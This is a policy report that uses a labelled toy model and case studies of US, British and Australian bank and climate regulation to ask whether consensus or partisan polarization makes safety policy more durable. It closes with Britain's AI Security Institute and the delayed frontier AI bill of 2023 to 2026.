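### A model with invented numbers

The Lakanal House and Grenfell fires suggest that a government may do little after a warning and much more after a disaster. A polarized country might do more after a warning, because one party wants to act, but its policies may not last. The model below illustrates this trade-off using invented inputs, not estimates.

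Suppose there is one shock, either a warning or a disaster, and then two elections. The government may adopt a safety policy after the shock. If it does, the winner of each election has a fixed chance of reversing it.

| | Retreat by consensus | Partisan polarization |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of action after a warning** | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| **Chance of action after a disaster** | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| **Chance of reversal at each election** | 0.10 | 0.35 |
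| **Policy in force after two elections, following a warning** | 0.081 | 0.148 |
| **Policy in force after two elections, following a disaster** | 0.648 | 0.296 |

The last two rows follow from the first three. Under consensus, a policy has a 0.90 chance of surviving each election, so the result after a warning is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.081. Under polarization, the result is 0.35 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.148. Polarization therefore does better after a warning, but consensus does much better after a disaster.

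Whether consensus or polarization does better overall depends on *w*, the share of shocks that are warnings. The average chance that a policy is in force after two elections is 0.081*w* + 0.648(1 − *w*) under consensus and 0.148*w* + 0.296(1 − *w*) under polarization. Polarization does better only if *w* is above about 0.84, which means a little over five warnings for every disaster.

That condition may not be hard to meet. In aviation, near misses greatly outnumber crashes. But ministers never hear about many near misses, and a near miss cannot lead to a law if nobody in government knows about it. So only the warnings that officials notice should count, and officials may notice fewer of them after a retreat by consensus.

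The average is also based on the assumption that all disasters are recoverable. If the first disaster cannot be undone, as might be true of an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, a good response afterwards does little good. The important figure is then the chance that a policy adopted after a warning is still in force when the disaster arrives. That chance is at first 0.35 under polarization and 0.10 under consensus. Polarization keeps a smaller advantage after two elections, but by the fourth the chances are 0.062 under polarization and 0.066 under consensus, because so many of the polarized country's policies are no longer in force. Polarization is therefore more useful against a disaster a few years away than against one decades away.

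The 84% figure is very sensitive to how often a polarized country reverses its policies. The next table changes only that input.

| Chance of reversal at each election under polarization | In force after a warning | In force after a disaster | Share of warnings above which polarization does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.10** | 0.284 | 0.567 | 29% |
| **0.20** | 0.224 | 0.448 | 58% |
| **0.35** | 0.148 | 0.296 | 84% |
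| **0.50** | 0.088 | 0.175 | 99% |

If the chance of reversal is above about 0.52, polarization does worse than consensus even after a warning. If the chance is 0.10, the same as under consensus, polarization does better whenever more than 29% of shocks are warnings. A country whose laws are hard to repeal could therefore get much of the benefit of polarization with less of the harm. Polarization would be much more damaging in a country where a minister can undo a policy just by announcing it.

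The model leaves out re-enactment, in which a party that has defended a policy restores it after its rivals repeal it. Suppose the winner of the second election has a 35% chance of restoring a policy that was repealed after the first. If restoration happens only under polarization, the threshold falls from 84% to about 71%. The policy would still have been missing for several years, and the safety body might have lost its staff.

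The model also includes only one shock, while real governments usually get several warnings. If five warnings each had an independent chance of producing action, at least one would lead to action 41% of the time under consensus and 88% of the time under polarization. But the warnings before Grenfell were probably not independent. Officials who dismissed one cladding fire because they thought one like it could not happen in Britain could dismiss the next for the same reason.

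The model also doesn't account for the quality of a policy. Compensation for hospitals counts as action if a minister calls it safety policy, and a hurried ban counts as much as a well-designed test. Finally, the model assumes that a country stays in the same column after the shock. But parties that had all neglected AI safety might start blaming each other for a disaster. They could pass a law together within months and be fighting over it by the next election, and a 0.10 chance of reversal would then be much too low.

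## Bank regulation and climate policy as earlier cases

Republicans and Democrats loosened American financial regulation together in 1999 and 2000, then divided almost completely over how to repair it after the 2008 crash. British parties had also agreed on loose regulation before the crash, but afterward they agreed on most of the repairs. Climate policy brought long agreement among British parties, a long dispute between American parties, and an Australian law that one party passed and the other repealed.

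The five measures of recoverability also apply to bank regulation and climate policy, except that access here means officials' access to a bank's books or a company's emissions data rather than to AI models.

### Loosening bank rules together

After the bank failures of the Great Depression, Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated banks that take deposits from firms that trade in securities. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 removed much of that separation. According to Voteview's *Key Vote 106th Congress > Senate > Vote 354*, the act let one holding company own banks, securities firms and insurers if its banks were well capitalised and well managed.

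On 4 November 1999, the Senate passed the final version of the Financial Services Modernization Act 90–8 and the House passed it 362–57, according to the Senate Banking Committee. Seven of the eight senators who voted against it were Democrats, but 38 Democratic senators voted for it and Bill Clinton, a Democratic president, signed it. In the Congressional Record's *Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999* (1999), Trent Lott, the Republican Senate leader, said that administrations of both parties had tried to make this change during his 27 years in Congress.

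The parties argued more about the details. *Conference Report on S. 900, Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (LaFalce, 1999), a speech by a Democratic supporter of the bill, contrasts the House's first version, which passed 343–86 with votes from both parties, with the Senate's partisan first version. Congress also knew that very large banks could be dangerous. In the act, it ordered the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to study whether such banks should have to issue debt whose holders would lose money before the deposit insurance fund did, but the study did not require any bank to change anything.

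The second law concerned derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked publicly whether privately negotiated derivatives needed more regulation. The Treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected. That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the New York Federal Reserve arranged for 14 banks to rescue it. In this report's terms the episode was a warning, because it revealed a danger without causing great harm. The next month Congress barred Born's commission from writing new derivatives rules for six months.

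Two years later Congress put most such contracts beyond the commission's reach. The House passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act by 377–4 in October 2000, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > House > Vote 1146*. American Banker's *Legislative Update* reports that the bill then stalled in the Senate because of concerns that it did too little to protect banks' swaps, a common type of derivative, from regulation. The most effective resistance therefore came from people who wanted the bill to deregulate more. In December Congress put a revised version into a large spending bill, which the House passed by 292–60, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > House > Vote 1209*. The second vote is weak evidence of members' views on derivatives, because they were also voting on much of the federal budget.

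Some of the retreat from bank regulation happened without any new law. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to ban unfair mortgage practices, but the Federal Reserve did little with it until July 2008, after the market for the riskiest mortgages had collapsed. This was policy drift, because the law stayed the same while mortgage lending changed.

In Britain, the Labour government that took office in 1997 moved bank supervision from the Bank of England to a new Financial Services Authority (FSA). Ministers then pressed the FSA to regulate gently. In 2005 Prime Minister Tony Blair complained that the FSA was seen as inhibiting perfectly respectable companies, and Finance Minister Gordon Brown promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch".

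The Conservatives might have attacked this, but many of them thought Britain still had too much regulation. In August 2007 a Conservative policy group recommended ending much of the regulation of mortgage lending. Four weeks later, customers of the mortgage lender Northern Rock queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. In its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA said that politicians had persistently stressed the need for light-touch regulation and London's competitive position, but it did not treat this as an excuse for its own mistakes.

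How much these decisions contributed to the crash is disputed. Lehman Brothers was an independent investment bank and Northern Rock an ordinary mortgage lender, and both could have failed the same way with Glass-Steagall intact. The derivatives law is easier to connect with the damage, because the insurer AIG had sold huge amounts of protection against defaults in a market that no regulator properly supervised. The cross-party votes are therefore evidence that the parties became less cautious together, but not that each law they passed helped cause the crash.

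### Two ways to repair the rules

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion the next day. In October the British government announced that it would put £37 billion into three banks. The crisis was harder to ignore than most warnings, and it hit the United States and Britain at about the same time, which makes their responses easier to compare.

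The first important American step to repair the banks used existing institutions. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and other regulators tested whether the 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a deeper recession. In May they announced that ten of the companies needed another $75 billion of capital in total. The regulators already had examiners, legal powers and access to the banks' books, so they could finish the tests within eight months of Lehman's failure, while Congress was still arguing about new legislation.

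That legislation was the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Barack Obama signed on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. It required most standard swaps to pass through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect money in advance in case one of them defaults. It also required regular stress tests of large banks, gave the government a way to wind up failing financial companies, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to regulate products such as mortgages and credit cards.

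The House passed the final version of the Dodd-Frank Act by 237–192 and the Senate by 60–39, with three Republicans in each chamber voting for it. The Senate majority needed its three Republicans to get past a filibuster, so the bill's sponsors dropped a $19 billion charge on large financial firms to keep their support. Republicans who opposed the bill argued that it would burden small banks and make future bailouts more likely.

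The parties also disagreed about what had caused the crash. The commission Congress had set up to investigate it reported in January 2011, six months after Dodd-Frank became law. Its members' explanations came too late to shape the law, though they could still be used to defend or attack it. The six Democratic appointees blamed weak regulation and reckless firms. Three of the four Republican appointees put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth blamed government housing policy.

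Britain's first permanent reform, the Banking Act 2009, came sooner, taking effect five months after Lehman failed. It let officials take over a failing bank and sell its healthy parts. The Bank of England used it in March 2009 on the Dunfermline Building Society, a Scottish mortgage lender. But the law came 17 months after the run on Northern Rock, because that run had led only to temporary powers.

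A coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats replaced Labour in 2010. It abolished the FSA, gave most bank supervision back to the Bank of England and set up a separate regulator for financial conduct. Labour disputed parts of this plan, which implied that Labour's own system had failed. But on the structure of banks, Labour mostly complained that the coalition was too gentle. Ed Balls, its finance spokesman, apologised in 2011 for Labour's part in regulating banks too lightly.

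The result was in some ways stricter than the American law. Under an act of 2013, large British banks had to separate their branches and household deposits from riskier trading, a rule known as ring-fencing. The act also made named senior managers answerable for failures in their areas, a measure that came from a parliamentary commission with members from all three main parties. But ring-fencing did not bind banks until January 2019, more than ten years after the crash. Britain deliberately gave the banks time to reorganise, so agreement between the parties does not account for all of the delay. Still, that agreement did not produce major structural reform faster than the party fight in America did.

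The Democrats were able to pass Dodd-Frank because they held the presidency and large majorities in both houses. If the crash had come two years later, after the Republicans won the House in 2010, the same disagreement could have blocked most of the law. In Britain, both main parties were willing to act, so the date of the next election mattered less.

### What lasted

Republicans tried to undo large parts of Dodd-Frank after winning the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2016. Their main bill passed the House in June 2017 by 233–186, without a single Democratic vote, but did not pass the Senate. A narrower bill became law in 2018 with votes from 16 Democratic senators and 33 House Democrats. It raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve then relaxed its rules for many of the banks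 between those sizes.

Silicon Valley Bank, one of them, had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first and its own supervisors next, but also found that the looser rules and a gentler approach to supervision had made the supervisors' job harder. It is uncertain whether the old rules would have saved the bank. The two parties together made the largest successful cut to Dodd-Frank's banking rules in those years, which complicates the picture of a law that one party defended and the other attacked.

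Democrats and Republicans have fought over the CFPB since it opened in 2011. Its founders tried to protect it by establishing it in statute and funding it through the Federal Reserve, so Congress does not set its budget each year. The Supreme Court upheld this funding arrangement in 2024, but in 2025 Congress used a budget law to cut the cap on that funding by nearly half.

The Trump administration went further and tried to dismiss up to 90% of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff. After several defeats in court, it proposed to cut about two-thirds instead (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let the smaller plan go ahead immediately. A district judge then approved an agreement between the bureau and its union that froze mass layoffs until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Kate Berry,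 *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

In September, the Senate Banking Committee voted 13–11 along party lines to approve the nomination of Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive. The administration said Johnson could consider whether to revive the layoffs, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The layoffs therefore remained possible, although the courts had postponed the decision.

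They could not make the bureau do much work in the meantime. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published in December 2026, Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and withdrawn or dismissed 57% of its enforcement cases. It had opened one new enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Its staff had fallen by 679, or almost 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026, all through retirements and voluntary departures.

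The bureau says it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits of its legal authority. It also stopped taking part in examinations with state regulators and said it would give less attention to institutions that states already supervised well. GAO notes that the bureau has not identified these institutions. The bureau also did not answer questions about trends in its supervision, so Congress has little information about the effects.

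Democrats have defended the bureau throughout. House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Leads First Democratic Hearing Since November’s Landslide Victory* (2026) describes how they requested the audit and used a rule that lets the minority party call its own witnesses. One witness had worked at the bureau. These efforts kept the cuts in public view and made it more likely that a Democratic administration would have a plan to reverse them, but they did not restart any examinations.

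The British reforms have been less contested, but both parties have begun to loosen them. In 2023 a Conservative government gave the main financial regulators a secondary objective of promoting growth and international competitiveness, and the regulators abolished a cap on bankers' bonuses. Labour said it would not bring the cap back. After it won the 2024 election, its finance minister, Rachel Reeves, argued that the rules made after the crash had gone too far in eliminating risk. In February 2025 the government raised the threshold for ring-fencing from £25 billion of core deposits to £35 billion. That December the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for how much capital the banking system needs, from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%.

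Some loosening may be sensible, because the bonus cap had encouraged banks to raise fixed salaries, which are harder to cut in a bad year, and a threshold fixed in pounds becomes stricter as prices rise. But the language of growth and competitiveness closely resembles that of 2005, and again no large party has a strong reason to object.

| Measure | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff and expertise** | Bank supervisors were able to test banks within months; the CFPB later lost almost 40% of its staff | Most FSA staff moved to its successors |
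| **Legal basis** | Dodd-Frank survives, with changes in 2018 and a lower limit on the CFPB's funding | The reforms survive, with a growth objective added |
| **Access to books** | Examiners keep their legal rights, but the CFPB uses them much less | Supervisors keep their legal rights |
| **Time from Lehman's failure to action** | 8 months for stress test results, 22 months for Dodd-Frank | 5 months for the Banking Act, over 10 years for ring-fencing |
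| **Changes of government** | Clearing and stress tests lasted; CFPB enforcement nearly stopped | Most rules lasted, and both parties loosened some |

A new CFPB director would still have the agency's legal powers and could order examinations on the first day, but replacing hundreds of experienced people would take much longer. British regulators have not lost staff on a comparable scale, so they are probably better able to respond to the next banking crisis, provided that the loosening has not made a crisis more likely.

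### Britain's climate law

In Britain, party competition helped to produce agreement between the parties on climate policy. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in 2005, wanted to show that his party had changed, and in 2006 he joined environmental campaigners in calling for a climate bill. The Labour government did not want to lose the issue to the Conservatives and introduced one. The House of Commons approved it by 463–3 on 28 October 2008, about six weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, although the financial crisis could easily have given every party an excuse to postpone it.

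The Climate Change Act set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. It also requires the government to set a limit on emissions for each five-year period well in advance and publish plans for meeting it. A small expert body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the limits and reports to Parliament on progress every year, and ministers have to reply. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the target to 100%, or net zero, and the Commons approved the change without a formal vote.

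The act left ministers free to choose their policies and to weaken them. In 2023 a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. The Climate Change Committee went without a permanent chair for about two years. But the act also gave outsiders grounds to challenge the government in court. In 2022 and 2024, campaign groups persuaded the High Court that the government's plans did not meet the act's requirements, and ministers had to write new ones. A government that had quietly lost interest would have found such a ruling much harder to ignore than a critical report.

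The agreement between the parties lasted nearly 17 years. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, arguing that it made energy more expensive. Theresa May, the former Conservative prime minister whose government had adopted the net zero target, called this a catastrophic mistake. The Conservatives were losing voters to Reform UK, a party to their right that opposed net zero, so Badenoch also had an electoral reason to promise repeal.

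Like other British statutes, the act had no special protection against a Commons majority. For 17 years it had seemed secure mainly because no party that might win an election wanted to repeal it.

### The American quarrel over climate

The American parties were once closer on climate policy. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, or that would seriously harm the economy. In 2008 both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a national limit on emissions with permits that companies could trade. A bill to create such a system passed the House 219–212 the next year, with eight Republican votes, but the Senate never voted on it.

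In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tried to explain why Republican voters had become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into quarterly measures of scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and yearly measures for 1986 to 2014. They then used software to analyse news coverage from the same years for possible causes, including statements by politicians from each party.

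Scepticism moved with cues from party leaders, especially those from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula interpret this as a backlash. They argue that Republican voters could infer which side they were on from hearing Democrats talk about climate science, without a Republican leader telling them it was wrong. John Zaller's theory of opinion, described earlier, predicts that people will resist messages from the other party, but here such messages seem to have pushed people further away.

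Polls and news coverage change for many reasons at once, so the historical data alone cannot show that party cues changed opinion. Democrats talked most about climate when they were also proposing laws that might raise energy prices, and Republicans could have been reacting to those proposals. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment in which they showed party cues to some of 3,000 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiment supports a causal effect, but it cannot show how much of a change over two decades came from such cues.

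Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared conservatives' doubts about climate change with their doubts about evolution, a theory that many American conservatives also reject but politicians rarely argue about. Tesler found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, following the news should not have affected their views on climate change so much and their views on evolution not at all.

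This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a party will champion AI safety, because the party has to talk about the subject to keep it alive, and doing so may turn the other party's voters against it. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that attention to climate change followed news stories and outside events, for better and for worse. A champion can use such events to argue for action, and opponents can use them to argue against it. Still, Democrats could hardly have passed climate laws by staying silent. It may be more practical to find speakers from both parties early, as happened by accident in Britain when Cameron needed a new image.

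American climate policy has since reversed with almost every change of president. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The Supreme Court suspended Obama's limits on power station emissions before they took effect, and Donald Trump's first administration replaced them. Joe Biden's administration then wrote new limits, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal in June 2025.

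In February 2026 the EPA also revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle emissions limits that relied on it. The finding had been the legal basis for federal climate rules under the Clean Air Act. Opponents sued. If the revocation stands, a future administration that wants new climate rules under that law will first have to make a new finding and defend it in court.

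Spending lasted somewhat better than rules. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered large tax credits for clean energy, passed the Senate 51–50 with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. By 2024, companies had announced factories in many Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. A 2025 law, which also passed the Senate on a vice president's tie-breaking vote, ended many credits for wind, solar and electric cars early but kept support for nuclear power and carbon capture. The investments created some defenders, as Eric Patashnik's work on reform suggests, but those defenders mostly protected technologies that Republicans already liked.

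### Australia's carbon price and the agencies that outlived it

Australia's two main parties both promised emissions trading at the 2007 election. The agreement broke down in 2009, when the opposition leader, Malcolm Turnbull, negotiated a deal with the Labor government and lost his party's leadership by one vote to Tony Abbott, who opposed the deal. Labor's carbon price passed the lower house by 74 votes to 72 in 2011, although the prime minister, Julia Gillard, had promised before the 2010 election not to introduce a carbon tax. From July 2012, large polluters had to pay A$23 per tonne of emissions.

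Abbott centred his 2013 campaign on repealing the carbon price, talking largely about electricity bills, and won. Parliament repealed it in July 2014, just over two years after it started.

The new government also wanted to close the public bodies that Labor had created, but those set up by law were much harder to close. The Climate Commission, which explained climate science to the public, had been created only by a ministerial decision. The government closed it the day after taking office, and its members continued their work as a charity funded by donations. The Climate Change Authority, which advises on targets, and the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, which invests in energy projects, had their own acts of Parliament. The government needed the Senate's approval to abolish them and could not get enough votes. Some senators from small parties who had helped to repeal the carbon price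 refused to close the agencies.

The surviving bodies did not fare equally well. The investment corporation, which earned returns and had partners in business, continued lending. The advisory authority was hollowed out, in the sense used earlier, as it lost most of its staff and a series of ministers ignored much of its advice.

Labor passed a new climate law less than four months after returning to office in May 2022. The law gave the Climate Change Authority a regular role in advising on targets and progress, and the government gave the investment corporation billions more for power lines. Labor also tightened the Safeguard Mechanism instead of bringing back the carbon price. Abbott's side had created the mechanism to limit emissions from about 200 large industrial sites, but the limits were so generous that they had little effect. Most of them began to fall by 4.9% a year from July 2023.

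Officials could do this fairly quickly because companies had kept reporting their emissions under a law that Parliament passed in 2007, before the parties split. The Clean Energy Regulator, which Labor had set up to run the carbon price, also still existed and could enforce the tighter limits. A government without data or a regulator might have needed several more years.

The restored policy, the Safeguard Mechanism, covers less than a third of Australia's emissions, compared with around 60% under the carbon price, although other policies now deal with some of the rest. The mechanism may not last either, since the Liberal Party, the larger partner in Abbott's old coalition, dropped its commitment to net zero in November 2025.

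| Measure | Britain | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff and expertise** | The committee kept its analysts but lacked a permanent chair for about two years | The EPA announced in 2025 that its workforce would shrink by about 23% | The advisory authority lost most of its staff; the investor and regulator kept working |
| **Legal basis** | One act, which a Commons majority can repeal | A general air pollution law, now without the finding that climate rules relied on | The carbon price lost its law; the main agencies kept theirs |
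| **Access to emissions data** | Large emitters have continued to report | The EPA proposed in 2025 to end reporting for most sources | Reporting continued throughout |
| **Time to action** | No single shock to measure from | Over three years from Biden's inauguration to the final power station rule | Nine years from repeal to tighter industrial limits, but 14 months from Labor's return to office |
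| **Changes of government** | The act outlasted two | Rules and treaty membership repeatedly reversed | The carbon price fell at the first change |

### Speed, strength and survival

These histories only partly support the idea that consensus makes recovery fast and polarization makes it fragile. After the crash, Britain passed its first permanent law much sooner than the United States but took longer over structural reform. In Australia, the party that cared about climate policy restored some of it within months of winning, but had to wait eight years to win. Agreement between parties seems to help most when a disaster has already happened and ministers want to act, while a party that champions the policy helps most when it wins an election, whether or not there has been a disaster.

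The strength of the rules depends even less clearly on whether they passed by consensus or on party lines. Britain's ring-fence and its rules for senior managers came from broad agreement, while Dodd-Frank came from a partisan fight and covered far more of the financial system. The Democrats dropped a charge on large firms from the bill to win a few Republican votes. Broad agreement can also produce weak rules, as it did in the near-unanimous votes of 1999 and 2000.

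The shared policies lasted longer, at least for a time. The Climate Change Act has survived five general elections, whereas Australia repealed its carbon price after one. Dodd-Frank is harder to classify, but most of it has survived four presidential elections. In the previous section's invented model, where each election brings a 35% chance of reversal, a policy has only about an 18% chance of lasting that long (0.65⁴). One law cannot establish the true rate, but Dodd-Frank's survival suggests that 35% is too high for an American statute that opponents need 60 Senate votes to repeal.

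The same figure may be too low for American policies that rest on executive action. The US position on the Paris agreement has changed with every new president since 2016, and the CFPB went from dozens of enforcement cases a year to almost none, though its legal duties did not change. In both the American and Australian cases, a statute prevented abolition but could not make hostile officials use their powers.

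### Other explanations

The two cases differ in the size of their shocks as well as in their party politics. The 2008 crash was so large that even politicians who disliked regulation had to respond. Climate change has contributed to many floods and fires, but to no single event comparable to the collapse of Lehman Brothers. If bank rules recovered faster than climate rules, the size of the shock could explain the difference, even if party politics played no part.

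Visibility also matters, as the earlier comparison of oil spills and nuclear accidents suggested. Savers could see the queues outside Northern Rock. Carbon dioxide is invisible, and much of its harm falls on people in other countries or later decades, while a carbon price can appear on next month's electricity bill. Voters therefore noticed the cost that Abbott attacked but mostly could not see the benefit that Labor had to defend.

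The electoral system affects how easily parties can divide and what happens when they do. Britain's system usually gives one party a majority in the Commons with well under half the vote, so a change of government can mean a complete change of policy. Australia elects its Senate by proportional representation, which often gives small parties the deciding votes, as in 2014, when they saved the climate agencies. American primary elections let a fairly small number of committed voters punish a legislator who cooperates with the other party.

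Political scientists call an institution that can block change a veto point. The United States has many, including two chambers of Congress, the Senate filibuster, the president and the courts, while Britain has few. Veto points slow down new laws but also protect existing ones, which may explain why Dodd-Frank was slow to pass and hard to repeal. The difference between British and American bank reform could therefore come largely from the two countries' constitutions. If Britain had been polarized, it might have passed a similar law within six months and repealed it after the next election.

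Strong policies may also cause polarization, which would further complicate the comparison. An expensive rule gives companies a reason to find a party that will oppose it, while a lenient one is easy to accept. Australia's carbon price cost large polluters money from the first day. Britain's Climate Change Act imposed no direct cost on any company, and the parties began to disagree about it when the policies needed to meet its targets became more expensive. Some polarized policies may have been fragile mainly because they were demanding.

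### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

Bank regulation and climate policy in three countries provide five cases. There are at least five plausible explanations for how the cases differ, and no statistical method could separate those explanations with so few cases. The countries also influenced one another. For example, American and British bank regulators followed many of the same international capital standards, so their similar rules are not fully independent evidence.

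Another problem is that people study the votes of 1999 and 2000 because a crash followed. If both parties had loosened other rules and nothing had happened, few people would remember it, and most of those who did might call it a sensible reform. Looking only at retreats that ended in disaster makes retreat by consensus appear more dangerous than it may be. It can also make politicians look more careless than they were, since Dorgan and the other senators who voted against Gramm-Leach-Bliley had no more proof in 1999 than those who voted for it.

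Classifying the cases also takes judgement. British climate policy counts as having shared support until 2025 and as polarized afterwards, although some Conservatives had attacked it for years. American bank regulation was polarized after 2010, but both parties supported the loosening of 2018. Classifying these cases differently could make either kind of retreat look better.

When Lehman failed, American and British regulators also already employed thousands of people who knew how banks worked and had a legal right to see their accounts. AI safety mostly lacks that capacity, whereas in banking neither party politics nor a large shock was needed to create it in 2008. A fairer test of the two kinds of retreat would first list small, young regulators that had lost political support, and only then check which of them later faced a disaster.

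## Britain's retreat and return, 2023 to 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is small and young, which makes it a better comparison for other safety bodies than the bank regulators of 2008. But it never lost much political support. Between 2023 and 2026, ministers from both main parties put off a law on frontier AI while they kept paying for AISI's tests. The British retreat therefore shows what happens to a promised law when no large party insists on it, but it is weaker evidence on whether a government can rebuild a safety body that has lost its staff.

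### A Conservative institute

In a March 2023 white paper, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, without any new law. Two months later Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to that meeting. Sunak recalled the executives saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them.

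The government had already set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks, and several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release.

The week before the summit, Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, followed days after the summit. It contained no bill on frontier AI, although the Commons science committee, which had a Conservative chair, had asked for a narrow one in August. By February 2024 ministers accepted that binding rules might eventually be necessary, but thought it too early to write them.

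The parties therefore went into the July 2024 election disagreeing mainly about timing. The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* described the Conservatives as the party for less restricted innovation, although they also claimed to lead the world on AI safety. It grouped Labour and the Liberal Democrats as parties that wanted growth with guardrails. Labour made the most specific promise. Its manifesto, as quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, committed the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

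### Labour's missing bill

After Labour won the election, the new government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, but it did not list a bill. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the government would legislate in 2025 to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. By June 2025 he was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and it had been delayed until the next session of Parliament. The King's Speech that opened that session in 2026 did not include a frontier AI bill either.

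This fits two signs of retreat described earlier, since the promise grew vaguer each time and ministers found time for other technology laws, such as the data act Parliament passed in 2025. According to Westminster Brief, when an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough, a minister replied that rules already applied to AI at the point of use and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers over unregulated chatbots. Those powers may be useful, but they do not require a company to show AISI a new model before releasing it.

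Labour's hopes for growth and its wish to stay on good terms with Washington probably contributed to the delay. The Conservatives were badly placed to criticize it, because their own government had declined to legislate and had opposed a private member's bill from Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, that would have created an AI regulator. The Lords passed that bill in May 2024, but it lapsed when Sunak called the election. Holmes introduced it again in 2025, but the Labour government did not adopt it.

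In a Lords debate in January 2026, both sides mostly praised AISI. A Labour minister credited the previous government with establishing it, and another peer defended the Conservatives' record by pointing to the summit and the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). The opposition could have tried to embarrass the government by asking where the promised bill was, but the Conservatives could then have been asked whether they would vote for it.

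### What the renaming changed

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, so many people read the new name as another concession to Washington. The British government, however, had said it refused because the declaration did too little about national security.

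Kyle (2025) explained the name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee. He wanted it to reflect risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department would handle. AISI would gain a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

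In the letter, Kyle also cited the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and said that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The new name might have seemed to exclude the first kind of risk. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that AISI's work would not change, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the institute had focused on security from the start.

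AISI's later work is better evidence than these statements, because a minister who was abandoning research on loss of control could have made them too. In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. In March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister who later became minister for AI, told Parliament in a written answer that many experts took loss of control seriously and that AISI was researching it (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

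For the most serious risks, the renaming was mostly a change of wording. The announcement's emphasis on growth is more worrying. In it, the government also promoted a new agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, on using AI to improve public services and the economy. AISI's staff therefore answered to ministers who hoped Anthropic would help deliver growth and had a reason to dislike bad test results for its models, though nothing suggests that AISI softened any.

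### The people who kept asking

Select committees were the most consistent supporters of frontier AI rules, though they did not all agree. The Commons science committee asked for legislation under a Conservative chair and kept asking about it under a Labour one. In May 2024 it also raised concerns that some developers had not given AISI access to models before release. But in February 2024 the Lords committee on communications and digital policy said the government had focused too narrowly on safety and risked missing AI's economic benefits.

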